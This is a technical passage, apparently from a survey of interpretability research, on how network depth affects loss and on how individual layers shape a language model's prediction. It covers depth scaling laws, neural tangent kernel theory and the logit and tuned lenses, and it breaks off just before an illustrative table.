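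Depth therefore helped when a single layer could do the task only approximately. But the main version of this model is an ensemble by design, because every layer reads the same fixed inputs and cannot build on the results of earlier layers. It shows that averaging can produce the 1/L law, but not whether a network without this restriction would learn to average. The researchers also saw signs of the same law after making the model more like a standard transformer.

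The exponent is different if the layers follow a smooth curve. Each of the L layers takes a straight step of size 1/L, which misses the curve by an amount proportional to the square of the step size, or 1/L². If these errors are independent, their sum is proportional to √L/L² = 1/L^1.5. Squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/L³.

### Measuring the gain from depth

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls with its size and its training data, usually treating size as a single number. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory could not separate the gain from width or depth from the gain from more parameters. Liu and colleagues proposed a formula with a term for each:

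loss = c_m / m^α + c_L / L^β + c_D / D^δ + loss_0

Here m is the width (how many numbers the state contains), L is the number of layers, D is the amount of training data, and loss_0 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The first term arises because the model has limited room to represent features, and the second because it transforms those features imperfectly.

The researchers fitted the formula to data from the experiments behind the Chinchilla language model, which had trained models of many sizes. They used 203 results, leaving out the 40 with the highest losses, which were mostly from early in training. The fitted depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3 and the width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08. The formula's predictions differed from the measured losses by 0.4% on average. The fitted β is within one standard error of 1 but six standard errors from 3. When the researchers counted only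 L − 2 layers, because the first and last behave differently, β was 1.1 ± 0.2, which is closer to the prediction, though the change is small compared with the uncertainty.

Although the fit's average error is small, its depth and width terms are hard to tell apart because Chinchilla's deeper models were also wider, with depth growing roughly as the 0.67th power of width. Repeated fits to random resamples of the data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. That is surprisingly narrow compared with the ± 0.3 from the main fit, and the wider range seems safer to rely on. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not derive the formula from first principles.

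If both exponents are 1, the best width for a fixed number of parameters is proportional to depth, because the number of parameters grows roughly as m²L. The parameter count then grows as L³, and both size-related terms fall in inverse proportion to its cube root. This exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.34 that the original Chinchilla study found for total model size.

### A teacher with 128 layers

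To study the two regimes separately, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks (the students) to imitate a fixed 128-layer network (the teacher). The students had 6 to 48 layers. Every network's state consisted of 32 numbers, so any error by the students had to come from how they transformed the state. In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its state followed a smooth curve. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, and the state moved more like a random walk.

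Students of the random-walk teacher had a depth exponent close to 1 in all conditions. Their middle layers turned the state by equal amounts that shrank as 1/depth, and updates from neighbouring layers were nearly at right angles to each other, much as in the language models. Each layer can approximate the random walk's overall change from start to finish, but a student cannot follow the walk in small steps because the path has no smooth direction for a layer to match locally.

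With the smooth teacher, the exponent rose to about 3 once training had converged. Giving the students blocks that take more accurate steps along a curve raised the exponent to about 4 with the smooth teacher but left it at about 1 with the random-walk teacher, so the students of the two teachers were using their layers differently.

Before training had converged, however, students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1. At that stage, most of the error came from layers that had not yet learned their own step well, and such errors, when independent, also add up to a loss proportional to 1/L. This phase lasted much longer when the teacher's predictions were concentrated on a few answers, as a language model's often are. An exponent of 1 in a real language model therefore does not by itself rule out procedural assembly in a model that has not yet converged. Liu and colleagues set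 this possibility aside because they are interested in models after convergence.

The angles between updates are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they were smaller with the smooth teacher than with the random-walk teacher but still far from zero. Ensemble averaging is the single mechanism that best fits the evidence from language models. The researchers call it only the likely explanation and say they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same signature.

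### Two halves of Llama

Angles measure how much a layer changes the state, but not whether later layers build on the change. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured both, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. They first divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the state it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers.

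The direction of the updates changed at about the same point. For much of the first half, they tended to point against the current state, which suggests that layers were erasing some of what it contained. In the second half, they tended to point in the same direction as the state, strengthening what was already there. This pattern is less uniform than the even turns in Pythia, although sorting tokens into two clusters could easily miss a change at the midpoint.

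Part of the drop in relative size again comes from the running sum, because the state gets longer as updates accumulate. An update's length also does not determine its direct contribution to a logit. Csordás and colleagues therefore skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer's update changed:

relative change = (length of new update − old update) / (length of old update)

The measured effect was the largest value over all positions and ten problems, so one strong reaction was enough to make a layer look influential. Even so, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, while skipping one in the first half had much more. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the others for predicting the next token. They seem to make useful contributions largely independently of one another, which fits averaging well. The first half fits it less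 well, because layers that were independently attempting the same thing would not react so strongly to one another.

In another version, the researchers skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. For most layers in the second half of the model, skipping had almost no effect on the computations for those later tokens. The model appears to use what these layers add for the current prediction, not as an intermediate result to build on later.

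### Do deeper models do anything new?

Csordás and colleagues also compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map that predicted the larger model's state from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of the two models. If the larger model had kept the smaller one's steps and added new ones at the end, layer 14 of one model should have matched layer 14 of the other, and the larger model's last layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one.

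They conclude that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. The maps support this only as a comparison of where computation happens. The 14B model is also much wider, and what the maps failed to predict may include abilities that the smaller model lacks. Depth does have some value, since it predicted better performance in 132 openly available base models even after the researchers controlled for other aspects of size.

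If layers built on one another's results, problems with more steps should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, so that a higher average meant more use of late layers. The average did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers before the switch from erasing to strengthening stayed roughly constant across model sizes and task difficulties. It was also no higher in versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning, which suggests that those models improved by producing more text rather than by computing more deeply for each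 token.

Where the useful layers end depends heavily on the measure, however. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on a test of everyday language, the switch came at layer 43, but the model's most likely next tokens did not begin to resemble its final ones until layer 61. Even a single measure placed the boundary for a small reasoning model at layer 1 on school mathematics and layer 24 on competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable, so their results are better evidence against a large, consistent increase in depth use than for the claim that it is fixed.

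Some evidence also suggests that models can use depth more flexibly. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models on a relational reasoning task. Those trained with fewer constraints used more layers to combine information, and reached plausible answers earlier on easier versions. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics and found that later steps of a calculation used more layers. Residual connections therefore do not prevent a network from building up an answer in steps. What a model learns to predict, and how it is trained, may affect its use of depth as much as its architecture does.

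### Where layers are not alike

No version of the averaging account covers the first and last layers of the network. The first layer rotates the state by nearly a right angle in models of every depth that Liu and colleagues tested, and removing it harms language models more than removing any other layer. *DepthBench* (2026), which compared designs for residual connections, found that the first few layers were important in almost all of them. It left out the first quarter of each network when measuring how well the network used its later layers, because the early layers would otherwise have dominated the result.

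Layers with different functions could also produce similar turns in the middle. A 26-degree turn could reflect another attempt at the same estimate or entirely new information. Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. Extra layers would then enlarge the existing groups. This would reconcile the 1/depth law with the stages Lad and colleagues proposed and with the two halves of Llama.

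Tabular models give the clearest evidence on both sides. These transformers receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six of them and found that skipping a middle or late layer usually made little difference, while skipping an early one often did serious damage. They also trained a small model that ran a single layer up to six times. It performed almost identically to a model with six different layers and clearly better than a model that ran a single layer once. In these small models, performance depended on repeating the computation and hardly at all on having different weights at each step.

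*When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for TabPFN-3, a larger model that uses 24 layers for this part of its computation. Accuracy fell on average when the researchers replaced the layers with repeated runs of one trained layer, or changed their order. The states also lost the late phase in which they normally contract into fewer dimensions while the competing classes move apart. In this network, the later layers perform distinct steps whose order matters.

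The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Balef and colleagues trained their layer to run in a loop from the start, whereas Gong and colleagues repeated a layer that had been trained to run only once, in one place. A task may be solvable by repeating one layer even if a particular trained network uses specialised layers for it. Balef and colleagues had also found that swapping layers harms tabular models more than it harms language models.

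Gong and colleagues also used a separate classifier for each layer to measure which inputs benefit from later layers. Accuracy over 72 tasks rose from 82.2% after the third layer to 85.6% after the last. About 72% of individual predictions did not change after the tenth layer. The gains from further layers were largest for ambiguous rows, whose nearest neighbours in the table often belonged to another class. Averaging over all inputs can therefore make late layers look almost redundant even when they determine the answer for a minority of cases.

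## A theory in which learning is shared among all layers

Measuring how far each layer moves the state as a trained model runs does not show how much of what the model learned came from changes to that layer's weights, which is the layer's learning share. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) develops a mathematical theory that bears on this question. The book draws on research with Boris Hanin and borrows its approach from statistical physics. Just as physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas without following every molecule, the book calculates how a typical network behaves, given random starting weights. Most of it concerns multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention or residual connections.

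### One small training step

Suppose a network produces a single number f(x) for each input x, and the training set consists of inputs x_a with correct answers y_a. To reduce the squared errors, gradient descent changes each weight w slightly:

change in w = −η × sum over a of (f(x_a) − y_a) × ∂f(x_a)/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, and ∂f(x_a)/∂w is the sensitivity of the output for example a to that weight. The new weights also change the output for every other input x. To a close approximation, that change is the sum over all weights of ∂f(x)/∂w times the change in w. Substituting the first formula into this sum gives

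change in f(x) ≈ −η × sum over a of K(x, x_a) × (f(x_a) − y_a)

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights w of ∂f(x)/∂w × ∂f(x′)/∂w

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how similar two inputs are by how similarly the weights affect their outputs. If K(x, x_a) is large, correcting an error on x_a changes the output for x a great deal. If it is zero, the network learns nothing about x from x_a.

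Every weight belongs to one layer, so the sum over weights is also a sum over layers:

K = K_1 + K_2 + ... + K_L

The term K_l contains only the weights of layer l and determines that layer's share of the learning in the step. This split holds for networks of any width. If layers have different learning rates, each term also includes its layer's rate.

In a network with two weights, a layer's learning share can differ from its removal effect. The first layer multiplies the input by w = 1 and the second multiplies the result by v = 2, so f(x) = v × w × x. For x = 1 the output is 2. If the correct answer is 3 and η is 0.01, the step raises w by 0.02 and v by 0.01. The first layer's change adds 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 to the output and the second layer's adds 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the first layer's learning share is 80%. But setting either weight to zero reduces the output to zero, so the two removal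 effects are equal. The exact new output is 2.01 × 1.02 = 2.0502. The extra 0.0002 comes from the two changes acting together and becomes negligible with smaller steps.

### The prediction of an infinitely wide network

The kernel usually changes during training, because the sensitivities depend on the weights. In the two-weight example, K(1, 1) rises from 2² + 1² = 5 to about 5.08 in one step. With the book's scaling of weights and learning rates, this change shrinks as the hidden layers get wider. At infinite width, the kernel stays fixed throughout training and is the same for every random start.

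A fixed kernel makes it possible to write down the trained network's prediction without simulating the training. Each step adds some multiple of K(x, x_a) to f(x) for each training example. If the output starts at zero, it must therefore end as a sum of terms K(x, x_a) × c_a, with one coefficient c_a per example. Call the training inputs X, their answers Y, and the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs K(X, X). The network fits the training data only if K(X, X) c = Y, and solving for c gives

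f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)^-1 Y

Suppose there is one training example, x_1, with the answer 10. If K(x, x_1) = 3 and K(x_1, x_1) = 5, the prediction for x is 3/5 × 10 = 6. Roberts and Yaida show that, in this limit, training in many small steps leads to the same prediction as training in one large, specially chosen step. The prediction is also the same for different measures of error, provided that the network eventually fits the training data exactly.

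Statisticians call this formula kernel regression. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the conditions of one theorem that equates it with a trained network. The network must use ReLU (the function that sets negative numbers to zero), its hidden layers must all have the same, sufficiently large width, and the test inputs must all have length 1. Language models in use are far from meeting these conditions.

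Splitting the first kernel in the formula gives one term per layer:

f(x) = sum over l of K_l(x, X) K(X, X)^-1 Y

If a network has 50 layers and the terms are equal, each layer supplies 2% of the prediction, or 0.12 of the 6 in the example. In general, the shares can vary from input to input, and some can be negative.

If layer 12 had stayed frozen from the start, the other 49 layers would have trained until they fitted the data without it, so its 2% share does not mean that the prediction would have been 2% smaller. The factor K(X, X)^-1 involves all the layers, so with equal terms, both kernels in the formula would shrink to 49/50 of their size and the prediction would be exactly the same. Resetting layer 12 to its initial weights after training would reduce the output by 2%, because the other layers could no longer adjust. Deleting the layer from a plain network would destroy the output.

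This theory fits Zhang, Bengio and Singer's finding that resetting about half of the layers did little harm to a deep fully connected network. If every layer contributed an equal share of the learning, resetting half of them would halve every gap between logits without changing which logit was largest. But resetting the first layer alone did severe damage, which does not fit. Either that layer's share was much larger than the others', or the later layers had learned to depend on how training changed its output, which cannot happen when the kernel is fixed.

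### Equal learning by design

The layers' terms need not be equal. Roberts and Yaida calculate the kernel layer by layer and find that each new layer adds its own term and multiplies all the earlier terms by a factor that depends on the initial weights. If that factor is 0.9 in a 50-layer network, the first layer's term shrinks to 0.9^49, or about 0.6%, of its original size, and the first layer hardly learns. If the factor is 1.1, the term grows about 107-fold and training can become unstable. They therefore choose the spread of the initial weights so that the factor is 1, a condition they call criticality.

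Criticality removes exponential differences between layers, but milder ones can remain. Another principle, learning-rate equivalence, sets the learning rates so that no layer or type of parameter comes to dominate as the network grows. With ReLU, every layer uses the same rate, divided by the number of layers. The rate for each weight must also be divided by the width of the layer below, because otherwise the many weights would overwhelm the biases (constants that a layer adds). With the S-shaped function tanh, the rate for the biases must also fall from layer to layer, in inverse proportion to the layer's number. Roberts and Yaida wonder whether ReLU's simpler rule partly explains its popularity.

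Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, restates the aim as having every layer contribute equally to learning. "Equally" here means that the contributions stay of the same order as the network grows, so one layer's contribution could still be three times another's. The 2% figure therefore describes an idealised case of a recommended design and is not a measurement of an existing model. Yaida also remarked that practitioners did not systematically follow either of the main scaling rules theorists had proposed.

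### How a network learns while its neurons stay still

In a very wide network, the output can change a lot while each hidden neuron barely changes. Suppose the last hidden layer has n = 10,000 neurons, and the output is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by an output weight. These weights start with a typical size of 1/√n = 0.01, which keeps the sum from growing with the width.

Training moves each neuron in proportion to its output weight, since that weight determines how strongly the output depends on the neuron. Suppose the movements and output weights are both typically about 0.01 in size, and every movement is in the direction that helps. Each neuron then adds about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output, and 10,000 neurons together add about 1. Random movements of the same size would mostly cancel and change the output by only about 0.01.

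The output has therefore changed by 1, even though a typical neuron's activation, which is of order 1, has changed by only about 1%. In a network with a million neurons per layer, the activation would change by about 0.1%. *Neural Tangent Kernel* derives this 1/√n rate and attributes the change in the output to the collective effect of many neurons. Roberts and Yaida reach the same conclusion by calculating the average and the variance of a neuron's change, which both shrink as 1/n. They conclude that in the infinite-width limit, the hidden layers represent inputs just as they did before training.

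Activation maximisation would be nearly useless on such a network. The picture of a hidden neuron would look almost the same before and after training because it would depend mostly on the neuron's random initial weights. A probe could do better because it reads many neurons at once. If it weighted the neurons as the output weights do, it would detect a change about as large as the layer's original variation in that direction. But a probe could have read many other properties from the layer just as well before training, so a comparison with the untrained network would be essential.

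### Depth, width and changing features

Real networks have finite width, so their hidden neurons and kernels do change during training. Roberts and Yaida calculate the kernel's rate of change, which they call its differential. The differential is zero in the first layer and builds up through the later ones. Its main effect is proportional to the depth-to-width ratio, L/n, where L is the number of layers and n is the number of neurons in each. The ratio is 0.01 for 50 layers of 5,000 neurons and 0.1 for 50 layers of 500 neurons. The calculation leaves out effects of order (L/n)², which is 0.0001 and 0.01 in these cases. These figures show only how the effects scale, not their exact sizes.

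Raising the ratio of depth to width lets a network learn more about how to represent its inputs. It also increases the differences between networks that start from different random weights, which makes deep, narrow networks hard to train reliably. Roberts and Yaida therefore expect an intermediate ratio to work best.

Once the kernel changes, each layer's share depends on the other layers, because K_l depends on how they have changed so far. Layer 12's share, for example, would be different if layer 11 had learned something else. The shares still add up to the total change in the output if the training steps are small enough. The infinite-width formula cannot capture this dependence, and the book's finite-width solution requires smooth functions, so it does not cover the training of ReLU networks.

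### Features attached to weights

The theory also suggests an unusual answer to the question of what a network's features are. Kernel regression is equivalent to a linear model, which multiplies a list of features by adjustable coefficients and adds up the results. For an infinitely wide network, the features are the sensitivities ∂f(x)/∂w, one for each weight. If a weight connects neuron j in one layer to neuron k in the next, its feature is

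feature(x) = (activation of neuron j) × (sensitivity of the output to the input of neuron k)

The activation depends on the layers below, and the sensitivity depends on the layers above. A feature attached to a single weight therefore depends on the whole depth of the network. Roberts and Yaida distinguish these features from activations, which they called features earlier in the book.

At infinite width, the features are random and fixed, and training only finds a useful combination of them, so Roberts and Yaida call such networks "rather shallow in terms of model complexity, however deep they may appear". At finite width, the features adapt to the training data, and they call these effective features. In their simplest model, the trained network makes predictions as if each feature were the average of its initial and learned versions. Describing real networks requires further terms of similar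 size.

Roberts and Yaida discuss these features as a way to understand how a network learns and predicts, but do not mention visualising or probing them. In a 2022 forum post about the book, jylin04 made the link to interpretability, suggesting that effective features might be more natural units to study than neurons. One could look for the real or synthetic inputs that activate them most strongly, as researchers had done for neurons in image networks.

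This is a hypothesis, and jylin04 pointed out that it would be hard to test in practice because there are about as many effective features as weights. A network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons each has 50,000 neurons but about 50 million weights. Researchers might have to start with a toy network or find a good way to select or combine features. jylin04 also asked how circuits, in which some features are built from others, would fit into a description that treats all effective features alike.

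The infinite-width formula also does not single out one set of features. Roberts and Yaida explain that the prediction depends on the features only through the kernel, which is a sum of their products. Replacing two features, p and q, with (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 leaves that sum, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The formula alone therefore gives no reason to think that the features attached to single weights are the meaningful ones.

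The same formula can also explain predictions through training examples, because it expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of the training answers. The weights come from comparing the new input with the training inputs, and K_l is layer l's part of that comparison. Such an explanation would show which examples mattered, but not what the network recognised in them.

### Does the theory describe networks that barely learn features?

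A commenter on jylin04's post objected to the book's parametrisation, its rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with the size of the network. Under an alternative rule, the maximal update parametrisation, hidden neurons still change substantially during training even at infinite width. The commenter argued that under the book's rule, updates to the hidden layers shrink as a network widens, until training affects little more than the last layer. On this view, the theory is accurate only for networks that learn few features because their scaling was poorly chosen.

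Roberts and Yaida replied in the same thread that their rule is close to common practice and that both rules allow features to change at finite width, which every real network has. Their rule also preserves feature learning in ever larger networks if depth grows in proportion to width. They added that many successful networks, from simple perceptrons to GPT-3, have depth-to-width ratios of about 0.01 and at most 0.1, the range where their approximation should work well. Their methods cannot produce a formula for the trained network under the maximal update rule.

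The commenter is right that features freeze under the book's rule if width grows while depth stays fixed, but this limit does not describe a network of ordinary size, as Roberts and Yaida point out. GPT-3's small ratio is still weak evidence that the theory describes GPT-3 well. The book derives its results in detail for perceptrons, and the error can be large even when the ratio is small if the constants multiplying the ratio are large.

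Yaida's paper shows that the two rules are the ends of a continuous family. A number s runs from 0 for the book's rule to 1 for the maximal update rule, and the amount of feature learning depends on

γ = L / n^(1−s)

For a network with 50 layers of 10,000 neurons each, γ is 0.005 at s = 0, 0.5 at s = 1/2 and 50 at s = 1. When γ is small, the equations for training have an approximate solution. At s = 1, widening the network does not reduce γ, and the approximation fails. To keep γ constant as the width n grows, an engineer can increase the depth in proportion to n^(1−s). At s = 1/2, a network four times as wide would need to be twice as deep.

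As s increases, the output weights start smaller and the overall learning rate rises. In the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, the typical output weight at s = 1 would be 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Each neuron would then have to change by about 1, instead of 0.01, to change the output by 1, so pictures of single neurons would show some of what was learned.

Yaida derived the whole family from criticality and the requirement that every layer contribute equally to learning. The commenter's objection therefore counts against treating hidden neurons as nearly frozen and against relying on the book's formula for the trained network, but not against sharing learning among all layers, which is compatible with both rules.

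### Very deep residual networks

Depth-μP, which Greg Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, extends the maximal update rule to residual networks with many blocks. It divides each block's update by the square root of the number of blocks:

h_l = h_(l-1) + F_l(h_(l-1)) / √L

With 100 blocks, the multiplier is 0.1. Before training, the blocks' weights are random and independent, so their updates are roughly at right angles to each other. If each F_l has length 1, the scaled updates have length 0.1 and their sum has length of about √100 × 0.1 = 1. The changes that blocks learn tend to reinforce one another, so their lengths roughly add. Training changes each F_l by about 0.1, which the multiplier reduces to 0.01, and 100 such changes add up to about 1.

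Each block therefore supplies about 1% of the learned change, but its forward update has a length of 0.1, ten times the length of the part it learned. In a network like this, how far a block moves the state would be a poor guide to its share of the learning. The same caution applies to the measured updates of language models, because they include whatever the random initial weights still contribute.

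Dividing by L instead of √L would reduce the initial updates to 0.01 each and their total length to 0.1. As networks get deeper, this random part would disappear, and neighbouring blocks would do nearly the same thing. Yang and colleagues found that dividing by √L gives the best combination of feature learning and diversity between blocks when each block has only one layer of weights. Transformer blocks have several, and for such blocks they found basic limitations in every scaling rule of this type.

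Theoretical work from December 2025 traced the problem in two-layer blocks to each block's first layer, which stops learning features as the number of blocks grows. Adjusting that layer's learning rate for depth restored feature learning. Without the adjustment, the neurons between the two layers would look almost untrained, as they do in an infinitely wide network, even though the network as a whole had learned its task.

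## How a language model's next-token guess builds up

A layer's learning share concerns training, not how the finished model reaches a particular prediction. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running sum, so researchers can stop after any layer and convert the sum so far into a guess at the next token. They can also convert each layer's addition separately into scores for the possible next tokens.

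### Stopping the sum early

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), takes the steps that turn a transformer's final state into a prediction and applies them to the state after an earlier layer l:

guess_l = softmax(W_U × norm(h_l))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and the rows of the output matrix W_U are the tokens' unembedding vectors. The final state is h_l plus the updates of all later layers, so the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if those updates were zero. The lens needs no training or labels.

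nostalgebraist tried it on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, with the abstract of the paper on GPT-3 as input. After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor"), which later changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess went from "million" to a comma, although the text continued with "billion". The earliest layers usually gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right type. Somewhere in the middle a fairly good guess appeared, and the later layers adjusted it.

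The model can hold information about a word before the lens ranks that word highly. In another text, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurred twice. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word in the meantime to be able to copy it. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually high in the lens's ranking through the layers, so the model may have stored it there.

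An intermediate state may not make sense when multiplied by W_U. If each layer of a model rotated the state and the next layer's weights compensated, the model's final predictions could be the same as GPT-2's, but the logit lens would return nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why trained transformers tend not to do this. Residual connections pass the state on unchanged except for what a layer adds, so directions tend to keep their meaning. Weight decay, a common part of training that penalises the squares of the weights, also favours spreading a change over many layers. If an update's size is proportional to the weights behind it, one update of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while ten updates of size 0.1 have a total penalty of only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

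### A correction for each layer

These reasons hold better for some models than for others. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens requires that a concept at layer l already lie along the direction it will have at the output. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues found several models that violate this assumption. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top guess was often the input token in more than half of the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. Averaged over a text, its probabilities differed from the final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits from those of a Pythia model 75 times larger.

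Part of the problem is that later layers may add some constant amount on average, which the logit lens leaves out. The directions that represent things also shift gradually with depth. The tuned lens corrects for both:

tuned guess_l = softmax(W_U × norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l converts the state into the directions that the final layer uses, and the vector b_l supplies a constant. If A_l leaves the state unchanged and b_l is zero, this is the logit lens, and training starts from there. With the model's own weights frozen, training adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q:

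KL = sum over tokens of p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

The divergence is zero if the lens and the model give the same probabilities. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the lens gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.19. Because the training target is the model's own output rather than the true next word, training does not encourage the lens to learn anything the model has not learned.

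The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. A correction fitted to one layer of Pythia 12B also worked fairly well at neighbouring layers, as expected if the directions drift gradually. But the tuned lens is a trained probe, so its guesses may partly reflect what it learned in its own training. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's states. This tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, which suggests that the lens mostly relies on features the model uses.

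### Guess, then refine

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia's first layer, the top guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", more than 75% of the time, but those ten tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, almost 80% of these early guesses had changed to another token, as had nearly all the early guesses of rare tokens.

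Gupta and colleagues call this pattern guess-then-refine. Early layers have little context, and the best guess without context is a common token. As attention brings in more of the passage, the model replaces that guess with one that fits the context. Gupta and colleagues explain more about the early layers than Lad and colleagues, whose proposed stages of inference have candidates for the next token appearing only from about the midpoint of the network.

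However, the early guesses may come from the tuned lens rather than the model. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers, which Gupta and colleagues think happens because the logit lens cannot decode early states. They also retrained the tuned lens for Pythia after reducing the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common guess in early layers. This is evidence against the idea that the tuned lens favors frequent tokens only because they appeared so often in its training data.

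Results from a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are harder to reconcile with their account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first third of the layers, A_l did almost nothing, and the lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from b_l. That vector is the same for every input, so it holds no information about the passage. A constant fitted to a model's final predictions would favour frequent tokens, just as the early guesses do in the guess-then-refine account. A constant cannot fully explain the Pythia results, because the top guess there varied between passages, and the two studies used different models. Still, there is better evidence that early guesses are replaced than that the model's early layers propose them.

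### What settles early and what settles late

Gupta and colleagues' case study on questions with fixed answer options is more convincing because it includes a test that does not use the lens. Their datasets included MMLU, which has academic questions with options A to D, and a set of questions asking whether a text was positive or negative. According to the tuned lens, the models moved the valid options to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of their layers and chose between them in the second half. On the sentiment questions, Pythia's top-ranked answer was, on average, "positive" until the last layer.

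They then took the state at the answer position from a sentiment question and copied it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the lens first showed only valid options in the top places. In Llama 3 8B the two layers did not match, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top sentiment answers.

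The test shows that the state at the answer position determines the type of answer from about the middle of the network on, though earlier layers may also have had information about the type. As in Okamoto and Sarti's Llama experiment, the researchers replaced the state at only one position, so later layers could presumably get the MMLU options again from the rest of the prompt.

The second case study used facts whose answers take one to three tokens, such as "New York City", and included only correct answers. For three-token answers in Pythia, which has 32 layers, the first token reached the top of the ranking at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. "City" is much easier to predict because "New York" is already in the text by then. Single-token answers reached the top at around layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama 3 8B, compared with about 25 for the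 first token of longer answers in both models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model must anticipate the rest of a longer answer before it can start. But when they looked at wrong answers, the first token of a longer answer didn't need more layers than a single-token answer, so this explanation is uncertain. Later tokens still mostly needed fewer layers than earlier ones when the answer was wrong.

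Gupta and colleagues also sorted the predicted words by part of speech, with 100,000 passages per category for each model. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top at around layer 5 in Pythia and Llama 3 8B, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. This could be because easy words need less computation, but it could also be because the top-ranked words in early layers are often common ones. If a lens ranked "the" first for every passage at layer 1, it would be right whenever the final prediction was "the", even if the model had not yet processed the passage. Gupta and colleagues also measured when the word reached the top for the last time, but this has the same problem, because a word that is right by luck can stay at the top through the later layers.

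The depth at which a guess settles is also a poor sign of whether it is right. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) tracked the probability of the final choice across the layers of five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. On average, this probability rose abruptly at similar layers for right and wrong answers. Wrong answers nearly always settled slightly later, but the correlation between being wrong and settling later was below 0.3 in 80% of the model-dataset pairs.

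Such an abrupt rise in probability can occur even when no layer is unusually important. Suppose 24 blocks each add 0.5 to the logit gap between two answers, taking it from −6 to +6. The probability of the winning answer is 12% after block 8 and 88% after block 16, because softmax is steepest where the two logits are nearly equal. Blocks 9 to 16 look more important than the others, although every block added the same amount to the gap. Changes in logits are therefore a better measure of each layer's contribution than changes in probability.

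### Adding up the paths to one token

The logit lens gives the total so far. Direct logit attribution splits the final total into its terms, which are the direct contributions of the model's components:

logit of a = u_a · h_0 + sum over l of (u_a · attention_l + u_a · MLP_l)

Here u_a is the unembedding vector of answer a, and attention_l and MLP_l are the two parts of layer l's update. Apart from normalisation, a layer's direct contribution is the logit that the logit lens gives after the layer minus the one it gives before.

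In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give an example in which the sum has only three terms. They trained a transformer with one layer, about 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so the sum is exact. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN".

The logit of each candidate token is the sum of three paths. The direct path runs from the current token and its position straight to the output, and the other two run through attention and the MLP. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". None of them ranks "E" first, but all three give it a fairly high score, and it is the only token for which that is true. The scores in this table are invented to show how the sum works:

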